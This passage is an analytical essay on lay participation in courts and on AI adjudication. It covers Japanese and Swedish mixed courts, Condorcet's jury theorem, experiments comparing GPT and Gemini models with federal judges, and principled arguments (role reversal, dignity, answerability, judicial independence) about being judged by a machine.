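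Japan introduced its mixed courts in 2009, partly because of wrongful convictions in death penalty cases and a conviction rate of nearly 100%. According to Hans and colleagues, the rate has not fallen below 98% since. These courts hear only serious charges such as murder. In 2022 they handled 839 of the 58,664 criminal trials in Japan's district courts, or 1.4%, as Yanase reports in *The Saiban-in (Lay Judge) Trial System and Its Democratic Impact*.

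Citizens on mixed courts can be more merciful or harsher than the system is used to even when the conviction rate is stable, because that rate doesn't measure sentences or show how individual cases were decided. In one early trial, a mixed court acquitted a man who had carried drugs into Japan in chocolate tins and said he hadn't known about them. A higher court convicted him, but the Supreme Court restored the acquittal in 2012. Another mixed court sentenced two parents to 15 years each for the death of their baby daughter, although the prosecutor had asked for ten. The Supreme Court reduced both sentences in 2014 because the panel had departed too far from the usual range without a good reason.

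*Lay judges and the hesitant shift in Japan's criminal trial culture* gives a mixed assessment, based on court statistics and interviews with former lay judges. It reports that professional judges work hard to keep the atmosphere harmonious and the lay judges satisfied. Their control over the atmosphere may also discourage citizens from challenging the habits that the reform was meant to change.

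### Does it matter which lay people sit?

Another way to measure lay influence is to see whether verdicts change when different lay people sit on the case. If lay judges simply agreed with the professional judges, it would make no difference who they were.

*Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2015) tested this in Gothenburg, where a professional judge and three lay judges decide serious criminal cases, with one vote each. Political parties nominate the lay judges in proportion to their local strength. The court assigns lay judges to dates long before anyone knows which cases will come up, so the assignment is close to random. A panel with a member of a particular party should therefore receive, on average, the same mix of strong and weak cases as any other panel.

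The economists examined 956 cases of violence and threats from 2009 to 2012. When a panel included a member of the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party opposed to immigration, defendants with Arabic-sounding names were 17 percentage points more likely to be convicted. When it included a member of the Left Party, which has a feminist platform, the conviction rate in cases with a female victim was 14 percentage points higher.

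The 17-point estimate is probably based on about two dozen defendants, since 255 had Arabic-sounding names and a Sweden Democrat sat in 9% of cases. Its exact size is therefore uncertain, though the economists found a similar result when they varied their statistical methods. The Left Party figure is based on more defendants, roughly a hundred. Swedish asylum appeals also fail more often when a Sweden Democrat is on the panel.

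Yet judges recorded a dissent for only 8% of defendants, and professional judges wrote over a third of those dissents. Counting dissents alone would therefore make Swedish lay judges seem to hardly matter. Anwar and colleagues found two reasons for so few dissents. Some lay judges gave up a losing vote to make the decision unanimous, which changed nothing for the defendant. Others changed their minds. At least a third of the Left Party members' effect on their colleagues' votes was persuasion that could decide a case, while the Sweden Democrats influenced verdicts almost entirely through their own votes.

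The same economists had earlier studied more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties, in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012). The makeup of the jury pool varied by chance from day to day. Juries chosen from pools with no Black members convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of white defendants, compared with 71% and 73% when the pool had at least one Black member. Many pools had only one or two Black members, who often did not end up on the jury, so their presence may have affected verdicts partly by changing which other people the lawyers removed.

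Lay people clearly can change outcomes, but the direction depends on who they are. A Black defendant in Florida had reason to want a more representative jury, while a defendant with an Arabic name in Gothenburg had reason to fear one kind of lay judge. The Swedish evidence is a reason not to let political parties choose the panel. Choosing it by lottery would not remove prejudice, as the Florida results show, but it would stop a party from placing its own members in court.

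### Two explanations for high agreement

High agreement between lay people and professionals may mean that the lay people add little. They hear the same evidence and may defer to the professional, reaching the verdict the professional would have reached anyway. If so, a government could save money by removing them, with little effect on verdicts.

Alternatively, lay people may have most of their effect before the trial, because prosecutors who expect a sceptical jury drop weak cases or strengthen them. The cases that reach court are then so strong that judge and jury both convict, and agreement is high because the jury deters weak prosecutions. Removing the jury would change little in the first month and perhaps a lot within a few years, as prosecutors learned that they could win with weaker cases.

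The American figures fit a mixture of the two. Juries there acquit against the judge's view often enough to worry prosecutors, and Eisenberg and colleagues note that lawyers would take a local jury's reputation into account when deciding which cases to settle. The deterrence explanation is weaker in Japan, where prosecutors were already winning nearly every case before lay judges began to sit, so their caution must have had other causes. In Germany, too, a professional judge screens cases before trial, so lay judges can't be the only reason the remaining cases are strong. Deterrence also depends on lay judges sometimes disagreeing with the professionals, because prosecutors would eventually notice if they never did.

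Judges and juries should agree often whether juries add little or deter weak prosecutions, so agreement rates alone cannot show which is true. A study like the one in Gothenburg cannot show it either, because prosecutors there filed charges before they knew who would sit. Researchers would need a change that officials know about in advance and that affects only some offences. Suppose a country abolished juries for theft but kept them for robbery. If juries had been deterring weak prosecutions, prosecutors should begin to charge theft, but not robbery, on weaker evidence. To test this, experienced lawyers could rate the evidence in a random sample of files from before and after the reform, including cases that prosecutors had dropped, without knowing the dates. If the theft files looked the same in both periods, that would support the view that juries had added little.

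The English Bill to restrict jury trial could help test whether juries decide differently from professional judges if Parliament passes it, because the most serious offences would keep their juries and provide a comparison. The test would be imperfect because the Bill would also narrow appeals and let magistrates impose longer sentences, and either change could affect which cases prosecutors bring.

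### When are several judges better than one?

Even if lay people are no wiser than judges, a group may be right more often than its individual members. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed when this happens in his jury theorem of 1785. The theorem assumes that a group decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. If that chance is above 50%, the group's accuracy rises towards 100% as it grows, but if it is below 50%, adding members makes the group less likely to be right.

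If three judges decide independently and each is right 70% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1%, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. A majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such judges, the figure rises to 92%. But if each judge were right only 40% of the time, a majority of three would be right in 35% of cases and a majority of eleven in 25%.

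Some courts require unanimity to convict because it protects the innocent, even though more guilty defendants then escape conviction. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote will convict 21.6% of innocent defendants and 78.4% of guilty ones. Requiring all three to agree lowers those figures to 2.7% and 34.3%.

The assumption most likely to fail is that panel members make errors independently. If one AI model is right 70% of the time, three copies that make the same mistakes in the same cases are also right 70% of the time. Copies may give slightly different answers, and a panel can average out those random errors, but it can't correct an error that all the copies share. Different models may also share errors if their developers trained them on much the same text.

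Partial overlap also limits a group's accuracy. Suppose each member is right 70% of the time, but in half of all cases the evidence leads them all to the same answer, and in the other half they judge independently. A majority of three members is then right 74.2% of the time. Adding members cannot raise this above 85%, because the group will still get 30% of the first half wrong.

Human panels also make correlated errors. Twelve jurors who hear the same convincing liar may all believe him, and discussion makes their votes even less independent. Anwar and colleagues cite a survey of American jurors in which at least one juror would have voted differently alone in more than half of the unanimous verdicts. Condorcet's calculation therefore overstates how much accuracy a jury gains from having twelve votes, but it also leaves out the accuracy gained when jurors correct one another's memory.

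The theorem helps explain what a mixed court loses when its lay members defer. Suppose a professional judge is right 80% of the time and two lay judges are each right 70% of the time. If the lay judges always copy the professional, the court is right 80% of the time. If they decide independently and the majority rules, the court is right 82.6% of the time, even though each lay judge is less accurate than the professional. The gain disappears if the lay judges are not accurate enough. If each is right only 60% of the time, the court is right 74.4% of the time, which is less often than the professional alone.

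The same calculation applies to a lay panel that votes alongside an AI adjudicator. Its members can be less accurate than the software, but they have to be reasonably good and make different mistakes. Three copies of the agency's software will all refuse Marit's claim because they use the same incomplete income register, and so will three citizens who see only that register. A citizen who also asks Marit for her payslips has a chance of deciding correctly.

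## Do AI systems judge better or worse than people?

In experiments where someone else has already settled the facts, recent AI models apply legal rules more reliably than human judges do. This is a good argument for full automation, but it doesn't settle who judges better. A judge who departs from a rule may have misread it, dislike one of the parties, or be trying to avoid an unjust result, and a simple count of departures doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

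### Volokh's test

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Volokh (2019) proposed a test for when an AI system is good enough to be a judge. Legal AI was then at an early stage, so this was a thought experiment. Volokh would assess a system by its opinions, regardless of how it produced them. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would read opinions by the AI and by, say, ten human judges in the same cases, without knowing who wrote which. If the AI's opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average human judge's, the state should in principle accept it as a judge.

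Under what Volokh calls a modified John Henry test, an AI adjudicator would only have to match the people it might replace. For a small claims court that means an ordinary small claims judge, and for a supreme court it means an experienced appeal judge. The test is named after the folk hero who beat a steam drill in a race. The railroad couldn't hire a whole crew of John Henrys, so the drill only had to beat the average worker.

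Volokh also explains why a state might let AI decide cases without human review. A law firm partner reviews every brief a junior lawyer drafts until the firm promotes the junior, and after that the firm trusts the lawyer instead of checking each brief. If judges almost never needed to change an AI's drafts, their review would add cost and delay and leave room for their prejudices. They may favour a good-looking witness, a lawyer who is a friend, or the side that voters prefer. Volokh cites *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) as evidence that judges' feelings about the parties often affect their decisions in ways the law does not permit.

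An AI may have prejudices too, especially if its developers trained it on biased decisions, but its prejudices are easier to test for than a human judge's. An auditor can give the software the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race, and make sure it keeps no memory of the first version, whereas a human judge would notice the repetition.

Cost and speed matter too. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025), by people promoting their own tool for automated arbitration, opens by calling such arbitration predictable, efficient and "very cheap". They have an interest in saying so, but low cost is especially important to someone who can't afford a lawyer. To see the value of speed, suppose case workers and software each wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims, but the case workers take four months and the software takes a day. With the software, 95% of people with valid claims get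 their money nearly four months sooner, and the other 5% can start their appeals that much earlier.

Volokh expected AI adjudicators to be used first in private arbitration, because businesses can agree to it by contract. A consumer group and a business group could jointly choose test cases, agree on acceptable results, and approve an AI arbitrator only if it reached them.

The most debatable part of Volokh's proposal is its use of persuasiveness as the standard for judging opinions. He chose this standard because lawyers often disagree about which answer is correct, but a panel can at least report whether an opinion convinced it. The AI would draft the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible outcome, then issue the one that scored highest. But an opinion refusing Marit's benefit could fully convince a panel that never saw her missing payslip. Volokh accepts that fact-finding needs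 a different test, using recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later.

A panel could also miss rare faults. If an AI goes badly wrong in one case in 1,000, a panel that reads 100 of its opinions has about a 10% chance of seeing such an error. In an agency that decides a million claims a year, that fault would affect about 1,000 people.

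*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that Nyarko and colleagues found that law professors preferred an AI model's answers to students' contract law questions over answers from other professors. But explaining contract law to a student is easier than deciding a disputed case. The best evidence on deciding cases comes from experiments that researchers first ran on real judges.

### A war crimes appeal

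In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real one. An international tribunal had convicted Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, of aiding crimes that Bosnian Serb forces committed against Muslim civilians. The judges had to decide whether to uphold the conviction, and that depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that his help was "specifically directed" at the crimes.

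The researchers gave some judges an earlier decision holding that the prosecution did not have to prove this, which favoured upholding the conviction. They gave others a decision holding that the prosecution did have to prove it, which favoured overturning the conviction. They also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat regretted the violence and had helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war, while Borislav Vuković showed no remorse and had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The researchers regarded the differences between the defendants as legally irrelevant.

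Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Instead, the judges favoured Horvat over Vuković and gave the precedent no detectable weight. When Spamann and Kloehn later repeated the experiment with 91 students, the students mostly followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran then gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. The trial judgment was too long for the model to read at once, so it worked from summaries that it had written itself. When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction, the three groups did so at these rates:

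| Defendant | 31 federal judges | 91 students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 100% | 92% | 96% |

Only 31 judges were spread over the four combinations, so each of the judges' figures is based on about eight people. The results were also less clear when the precedent pointed the other way. GPT-4o then upheld convictions somewhat more often than the students did, which may mean that it tended to leave the lower court's decision in place.

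Some of the judges' departures from precedent may not have been errors, because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding and they were free to reject it. Posner and Saran add that a judge could arguably treat a defendant's remorse as evidence of his intent. However, the judges' written explanations gave ordinary legal reasons and never mentioned sympathy, so a panel like Volokh's could not have told from reading one of their opinions that the defendant's character had probably influenced the result.

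The reasons an AI gives may be no better a guide to what produced its decision than a human judge's reasons are. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner named this as one of three main obstacles to replacing human judges. The other two were that the network of institutions in which judges work is hard to reproduce, and that the way judges justify their decisions in public differs from how they actually make them.

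### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

War crimes appeals are rare, so critics could fairly object that the first study had little to do with a judge's normal work. The second experiment used a road accident. For *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to the damages. In the fictional case, Beatrice Parker is badly hurt in a car driven by her friend Gary Rodgers. A court has valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would receive the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law would cap this part of her damages at $250,000.

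The researchers asked some judges to imagine sitting in Wyoming, where the law of the place of the accident applies, and others in South Dakota, where a judge must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took that to be the state where both friends lived, which was never the state where the accident happened. Lawyers call Wyoming's test a rule, because it leaves the judge little to decide, and South Dakota's a standard, because the judge must weigh different considerations. The researchers also varied the place of the accident and whether Parker or Rodgers was more sympathetic, which produced eight versions of the case.

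In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, 25 times per version. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Sympathy for Parker or Rodgers had no clear effect on either the judges or GPT-5.

The judges' score of 52% is close to chance, but it understates their performance. The eight versions had unequal numbers of judges, and the score rises to 61% when each version counts equally. The judges scored about 77% under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran acknowledge that a South Dakota judge who chose the "wrong" state may have been using discretion that the standard allows, so the Wyoming figure is the better measure of plain legal error. GPT-5 still did much better on that measure, although the sample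 was small, with fewer than eight judges per version on average.

The judges' departures from the law tended to go against the Kansas cap, which the law called for in 46% of their cases but they applied in only 31%. When South Dakota's standard pointed to the cap and Parker was the more sympathetic party, just 18% followed the law. Many judges apparently thought that a badly injured woman should receive full compensation, whichever state's law applied. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind.

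The older GPT-4o also tended to avoid the cap. The only models less legally accurate than the judges were older ones that did not work through a problem in steps before answering, and the gap was small. Newer models thus seem both more accurate and more formalist.

GPT-5's 200 correct answers are much weaker evidence than 200 correct answers from different judges would be, because they came from one model deciding eight versions of a single dispute. If GPT-5 had misunderstood South Dakota law, it would probably have been wrong in most or all of its 100 South Dakota runs, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-5 also didn't have to establish the facts or look for sources, because the file contained a judge's findings of fact, a memorandum from each side and the full text of every source they cited. Those findings matter because a model that applied the earnings rule perfectly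 to the incomplete income register would still refuse Marit every time.

### Law or justice, but rarely both

Katz and Zamir (2026) tested formalism on a larger scale in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They ran six experiments with short invented cases in which following a rule conflicted with doing justice. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the cases, as did members of the public and legal professionals, including judges, for a total of about 50,000 decisions.

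People weighed the rule against the injustice, while the models mostly considered only one of the two. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide justly, they disregarded the law. Requiring them to give reasons or supplying precedents changed little. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for a party or to predict a judge's decision, but they remained far more rigid than people.

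A related experiment dealt with contracts in which one side had fallen into hardship. *AI and the Law*, a summary of this research, reports that people sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss, while GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

One possible explanation is that models learn law largely from written opinions, in which judges present their decisions as the result of legal rules. Posner and Saran call this the "official story". If the judges in the war crimes experiment are typical, judges leave their sympathies out of their opinions, so a model can't learn from published opinions when a judge will bend the rules. Posner and Saran also suggest that developers' safeguards may play a part. When they instructed GPT-4o to decide as human judges do, it still didn't.

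Katz and Zamir's results imply that whoever writes a model's instructions has great power over its decisions. A judge's balance between law and justice comes from training, temperament and years of hearing cases, and a minister can't easily alter it. An agency that used one of these models could make its decisions strict or lenient nationwide by changing a sentence in the prompt, and claimants might never find out.

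### Consistency

Most people would agree that defendants who did the same thing should get similar sentences. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average sentence than the individual judges' sentences were, which the study treats as a sign of greater accuracy.

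The finding on variation is more convincing than the one on accuracy, because being close to the judges' average is a sign of accuracy only if that average is about right. Critics of sentencing often think judges are too harsh or too lenient. Suppose five judges pass sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, and software always gives 9. The software is one year away from the judges' average of 8, while the judges are 2.4 years away from it on average. But if the right sentence were 5 years, the software would be wrong by 4 years and the judges by an average of 3.4.

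A model can also be consistent with itself but disagree with another model almost every time. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether someone should break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. Without any instruction to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The systems were advising a party rather than ruling on a case, but AI adjudicators could differ in the same way, and a court's choice of supplier might then decide a whole class of cases in advance.

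Posner and Saran cite a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) that repeatedly asked three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5) to decide the same invented disputes. Some of the models gave inconsistent answers in as many as half of the disputes, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness. These models are now old, and GPT-5's perfect score suggests that the problem has shrunk, at least where the law gives a clear answer.

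Later models' judgments still depend on things that should not matter. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simple criminal cases and changed the order of the evidence for and against guilt. The order affected both models' judgments, as it does people's, although the effect was weaker in GPT-5.2. Wording the prompt carefully did not reliably remove this effect. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* found that AI models were more consistent than human jurors but still biased, particularly against white defendants and in cases with multiple accusations.

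Consistency makes such biases more damaging, because they affect every similar case, but also easier to find and correct. Nobody can trace all the mistakes of 500 case workers who each misjudge a few claims for private reasons. But if one model misjudges every claim in which the damaging evidence comes first, an auditor can discover that in an afternoon, and the agency can fix it everywhere at once. This benefit depends on the agency checking for such errors, which it may not do.

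### When the right answer is known

All of these experiments measure an AI against a legal rule or against what other people decided. A better test would compare its decisions with the truth, which is rarely known. Research on bail came closest, because researchers can check whether a released defendant returned to court.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, was for years the best-known evidence that software could outperform judges. It examined arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Under the law there, bail judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The algorithm, which was not a language model, estimated that risk from the current charge, the defendant's criminal record and similar data. In a simulation, it could have reduced missed court appearances by up to 24.7% while jailing the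 same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed appearances. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then failed to return.

Comparing the algorithm with judges is difficult because, when it would have released a defendant whom the judge jailed, the records can't show whether he would have returned to court. The headline figures are based on the assumption that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar data. But the judge may have noticed something missing from the data, such as whether relatives had come to court to support him.

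The study avoided part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones who had similar caseloads. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The algorithm starts with the 90 defendants the lenient judges released, whose behaviour is known, and picks the ten riskiest to jail. If fewer of the remaining 80 miss court than of the 80 the strict judges released, the algorithm has chosen better, and no one has to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved. The algorithm did well on this comparison too. But the method can only test decisions to jail more people, so the claim that the algorithm could safely have released many more is less certain.

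Bail is also an unusually favourable case for software, because the judge has to predict something that later events will confirm or refute. By contrast, no later event will show whether a driver took reasonable care. Even in New York, a judge may have had aims that the measure left out, such as keeping a defendant from losing a job.

So far, there have been more public demonstrations of AI systems reaching verdicts on guilt than measurements of their accuracy. In October 2025 the University of North Carolina's law school staged a mock robbery trial with ChatGPT, Grok and Claude as the three jurors. They received a transcript of the proceedings and then deliberated in front of an audience. The event showed that AI systems can discuss evidence and respond to one another, but it could not show how often they would be right, because there was only one case and the defendant was fictional. The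 AI jurors also could not see the witnesses' faces. That may matter less than it seems because, as Volokh points out, people are not very good at telling from someone's manner whether they are lying.

### What counts as better

*AI and the Law* proposes judging AI decision-makers on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. The experiments suggest that recent models do well on consistency and, where the law is clear, on accuracy. The models differ most from people in their sensitivity to the circumstances of a case, and people disagree about how sensitive a judge should be.

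Three officials might depart from the rule in cases like Marit's. One misreads the threshold and refuses a woman who qualifies. Another refuses a woman because of her accent. The third approves a woman whose earnings fell short only because she spent two months nursing her father. A measure of obedience to the rule counts each of these as one error. The Wyoming judges departed from the law about 23% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many of them were confused and how many were trying to do justice.

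People who trust judges' instincts see formalism as a defect. At the April lecture, Posner pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner and Saran draw on legal realism, which holds that judges decide partly on moral and political grounds, whatever they write in their opinions. On that view, judges' departures from the rules may help the law develop and the public accept it, and an AI that always followed the rules could endanger the rule of law.

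The argument for applying the Kansas cap as written deserves equal weight. Elected legislators chose the cap, and a judge who evades it replaces their decision with a personal one. If Parker received the full $750,000, Rodgers would owe roughly half of it out of his own pocket. Mercy to the defendant in a criminal case may have no obvious victim, but in a civil dispute, mercy to one side usually takes money from the other. Parties also find it harder to settle when they can't predict whether a judge will follow the rule.

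Strict software might even help legislators make exceptions openly. If an AI adjudicator reliably applied the benefit rule, the agency could count how many people it refused because they had been caring for a parent, and legislators could decide whether to exempt them. When sympathetic case workers quietly approve some of those claims, the rule seems less harsh than it is, and claimants with stricter case workers get nothing.

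But some exceptions will still need a person with the power to make them. This evidence suggests that having that person reapply the rule would be a waste. If the software nearly always applied clear rules correctly, a reviewer who followed them 77% of the time, as the Wyoming judges did, would introduce more errors than they removed. People are more likely to be useful for finding facts missing from the file and for noticing when a rule produces a result its makers would not have wanted. The exceptions they make would need checking too. In the war crimes experiment, the judges were more lenient toward the defendant who had expressed regret, but they never wrote that this had made a difference.

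## Is it wrong in principle to be judged by a machine?

Suppose an AI adjudicator were as accurate as the best human judge in every kind of case, and just as good at knowing when to bend a rule. Many people would still object to it, though some objections would no longer apply. Solove and Matsumi (2024), for example, argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready for and may never be. If they are right, AI may never match a good judge in such cases, but that doesn't explain what would be wrong with an AI that did.

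Four arguments do not depend on the AI making more mistakes than people. In each, the last sentence is the conclusion and the others are the premises.

- Role reversal: Citizens are equals, so nobody should judge them who could not be judged in turn. An AI cannot stand trial or lose a benefit. So an AI should not judge people.
- Dignity: The state must not treat people as less than human. It does so when it judges them without any human hearing or understanding them. So a human should judge.
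- Answerability: The state may take someone's money or freedom only if somebody answers for the decision. An AI cannot take the blame. So a human must answer for what it decides.
- Independence: Courts can restrain a government only if the government cannot dictate their rulings. It could dictate rulings more easily if an AI made them. So AI should not replace judges.

Even if all four arguments were sound, not all of them would require a human judge. A human might instead sign the AI's decision or hear an appeal against it, and in some cases that person should perhaps be an ordinary citizen.

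### Could the judge be in the dock?

The first argument comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), by the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson. They argued that in a democracy, the people who judge should be open to judgment themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury, where a juror who convicts someone of dangerous driving is subject to the same law. They wanted a lasting defence of human judges because they expected the usual one, that humans catch errors machines miss, to weaken as machines improved.

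The argument has to rest on equality, because we are assuming that the AI's decisions are as good as jurors', even if jurors take more care knowing they could be tried themselves. Citizens who judge one another under laws that bind them all are governing themselves, whereas an AI would be applying laws to them that nobody could ever apply to it.

Human courts meet this standard unevenly. The state cannot deport its own citizens, so a citizen who decides asylum claims will never be in the applicant's position. A judge with a secure salary is unlikely ever to claim unemployment benefit. Many of today's judges therefore fail the standard if it requires a realistic chance of swapping places. Every human meets it if being bound by the law in some general way is enough, but then it's hard to see why such a remote possibility should matter. Defenders could reply that role reversal is a matter of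 degree, which would favour jurors drawn by lot over professional judges, and both over an AI.

Critics could also point out that an AI may judge the people who chose it. If legislators approve software that decides tax and benefit claims, including their own, they have much the same reason as a juror to want it to be fair. But they never have to look at a particular defendant and decide that he deserves prison. This difference matters in a manslaughter trial, though much less in Marit's case, because adding up twelve months of pay hardly counts as judging her.

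### Dignity and being heard

In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley asks whether the European right to a fair trial includes a right to a human judge. Lefley interprets the fair trial right in light of human dignity, which includes protection from dehumanisation. An AI judge might dehumanise people by failing to hear them or by denying them human judgment and empathy. Lefley concludes that there is a strong case for keeping human judges at the core of the process.

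*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes two legal philosophers with related views. Lon Fuller thought that adjudication differs from other ways of settling disputes because the people affected can present evidence and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron wrote that legal procedure treats people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own".

An AI might be able to hear people, depending on what being heard means. If it means that what Marit says can change the result, software could hear her by reading the missing payslip and approving her claim. Some human procedures offer less. English magistrates can convict people of minor offences, such as watching television without a licence, by reading the papers without a hearing. But being heard may also mean that somebody understands what it was like for Marit to lose her job. An AI might lack that understanding,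 as might a hurried case worker. Checking the AI's decisions would not show whether it understood her, because they could be accurate either way.

Sometimes a human hearing is the less dignified option. A woman whose violent partner left her penniless may have to prove it to get help, and she might rather type her account into a machine than tell a stranger. Respecting her would mean letting her choose. For benefit claims, then, dignity seems to require that people can reach a human if they want one, at the start or on appeal, but not that a human decides every claim.

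Criminal convictions are different because they condemn a person as well as imposing a penalty. If nobody has considered what the defendant did, it is unclear who is condemning him. Lefley's conclusion is most convincing here, and it requires a human who actually decides the case.

### Who answers for the decision?

In the 2026 essay *AI is showing up in court cases*, Chakravarti, who studies juries, argues that jurors need to feel the gravity of possibly hurting an innocent person. Chakravarti believes that a verdict shows the jurors' "willingness to bear accountability for imposing a punishment". The essay draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces the idea of reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who feared that judgment belonged to God. Whitman suggests that requiring unanimity comforted jurors because it spread the moral burden across twelve people.

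Yet jurors answer to almost no one. They don't have to explain their verdict, and each can tell himself that eleven others agreed. Judges do give reasons, and higher courts can reverse them, but in England and the United States people generally can't sue a judge over a ruling. If an innocent man spends ten years in prison, neither the jurors nor the judge will normally face any penalty. He has to hope that some institution will admit the mistake, release him and compensate him.

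An institution could do the same for the mistakes of an AI adjudicator. *From human in the loop to institutional oversight* argues that institutions should do more to oversee AI in courts, so that responsibility doesn't rest solely with individual judges. But institutions can divide responsibility until nobody has any. In the Horizon scandal, the Post Office, its software supplier, prosecution lawyers and the courts all had some part in the wrongful convictions, and victims waited years for anyone to accept blame. To reduce this risk, a law could name an official who must explain and correct the AI's errors and who would lose the job for hiding them.

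Naming an official would not satisfy Chakravarti, who wants the people who punish to struggle with the decision. Someone who sends a man to prison perhaps ought to find it hard, even when it is right. But if the prisoner would get the same sentence either way, it is difficult to say what he gains from someone else's unease. People who think punishment is something a community does to one of its members will probably care more about this struggle than people who think its purpose is to prevent crime.

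### Courts that a government could steer

In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, Winter is fairly optimistic about AI in courts. Winter thinks it can reduce discrimination, and that society may even have a duty to use it where it does better than people. The bail algorithm from New York also made policy choices easier to see by letting officials compare how many people they would jail, and of which races, at different levels of crime.

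Winter's main long-term worry is an advanced AI that could replace judges altogether. Courts without human judges might lose democratic legitimacy. Legislators could then justify writing increasingly specific rules that would leave the AI little discretion. Voters who disliked a ruling would blame the legislators for the law or for the choice of AI, and even political parties that valued independent courts might give in to the pressure. Power would move from the courts to the legislature, and minorities would lose an important protection against the majority. Winter considers this outcome uncertain but wants safeguards in place before any state takes the risk.

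The argument depends on a loss of legitimacy that may not happen if people come to trust AI adjudicators. Some would also welcome more detailed laws, since voters can remove legislators but usually not judges. Still, a legislature that writes detailed rules for everyone is less of a threat than one that can decide how the courts treat its opponents.

A more direct danger, which Winter does not discuss in these terms, is that whoever controlled the model might control every court at once. A government that wanted 1,000 judges to stop releasing protesters on bail would have to replace or frighten many of them, which would take time and attract attention. If one model decided every bail case, an official might get the same result in an afternoon by changing its instructions. Katz and Zamir's experiments suggest that a short instruction could be enough. Even an accurate AI would not remove this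 danger, because the next update may make it inaccurate.

Human courts also have a central point of control. A supreme court can change the law for every lower judge with one ruling. But it normally publishes the ruling with reasons, and lower judges can interpret it narrowly if they think it is wrong.

A state could protect an AI adjudicator from interference without assigning a human judge to every case. It could publish the model's instructions, let the courts rather than a ministry approve updates, and rerun a fixed set of old cases after each change to see which results differ. It could also use models from several suppliers. These measures would make secret interference harder, but a government determined enough to capture the courts might ignore them.

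Human judges can at least refuse to cooperate. Advocate's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (2026) argues for a judge who can see where the law is leading and say, "I cannot do this. There must be another way." A government would struggle to redirect 1,000 such judges. But judges have also obediently served oppressive governments, so having many judges is a protection only if enough of them are willing to refuse.

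### A right to a good machine

The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people have a general right to a human decision. His article "A Right to a Human Decision", discussed in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, examines several justifications for such a right and rejects them all. One is that humans might be more accurate across the whole population. Others are that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machines don't treat people as individuals, and that automated decisions may harm others besides the person concerned.

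Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the claims it rates as 90% likely to be valid are valid. According to the blog Notice & Comment, Huq's standard also covers due process and privacy, and Huq accepts technical and practical limits on automation.

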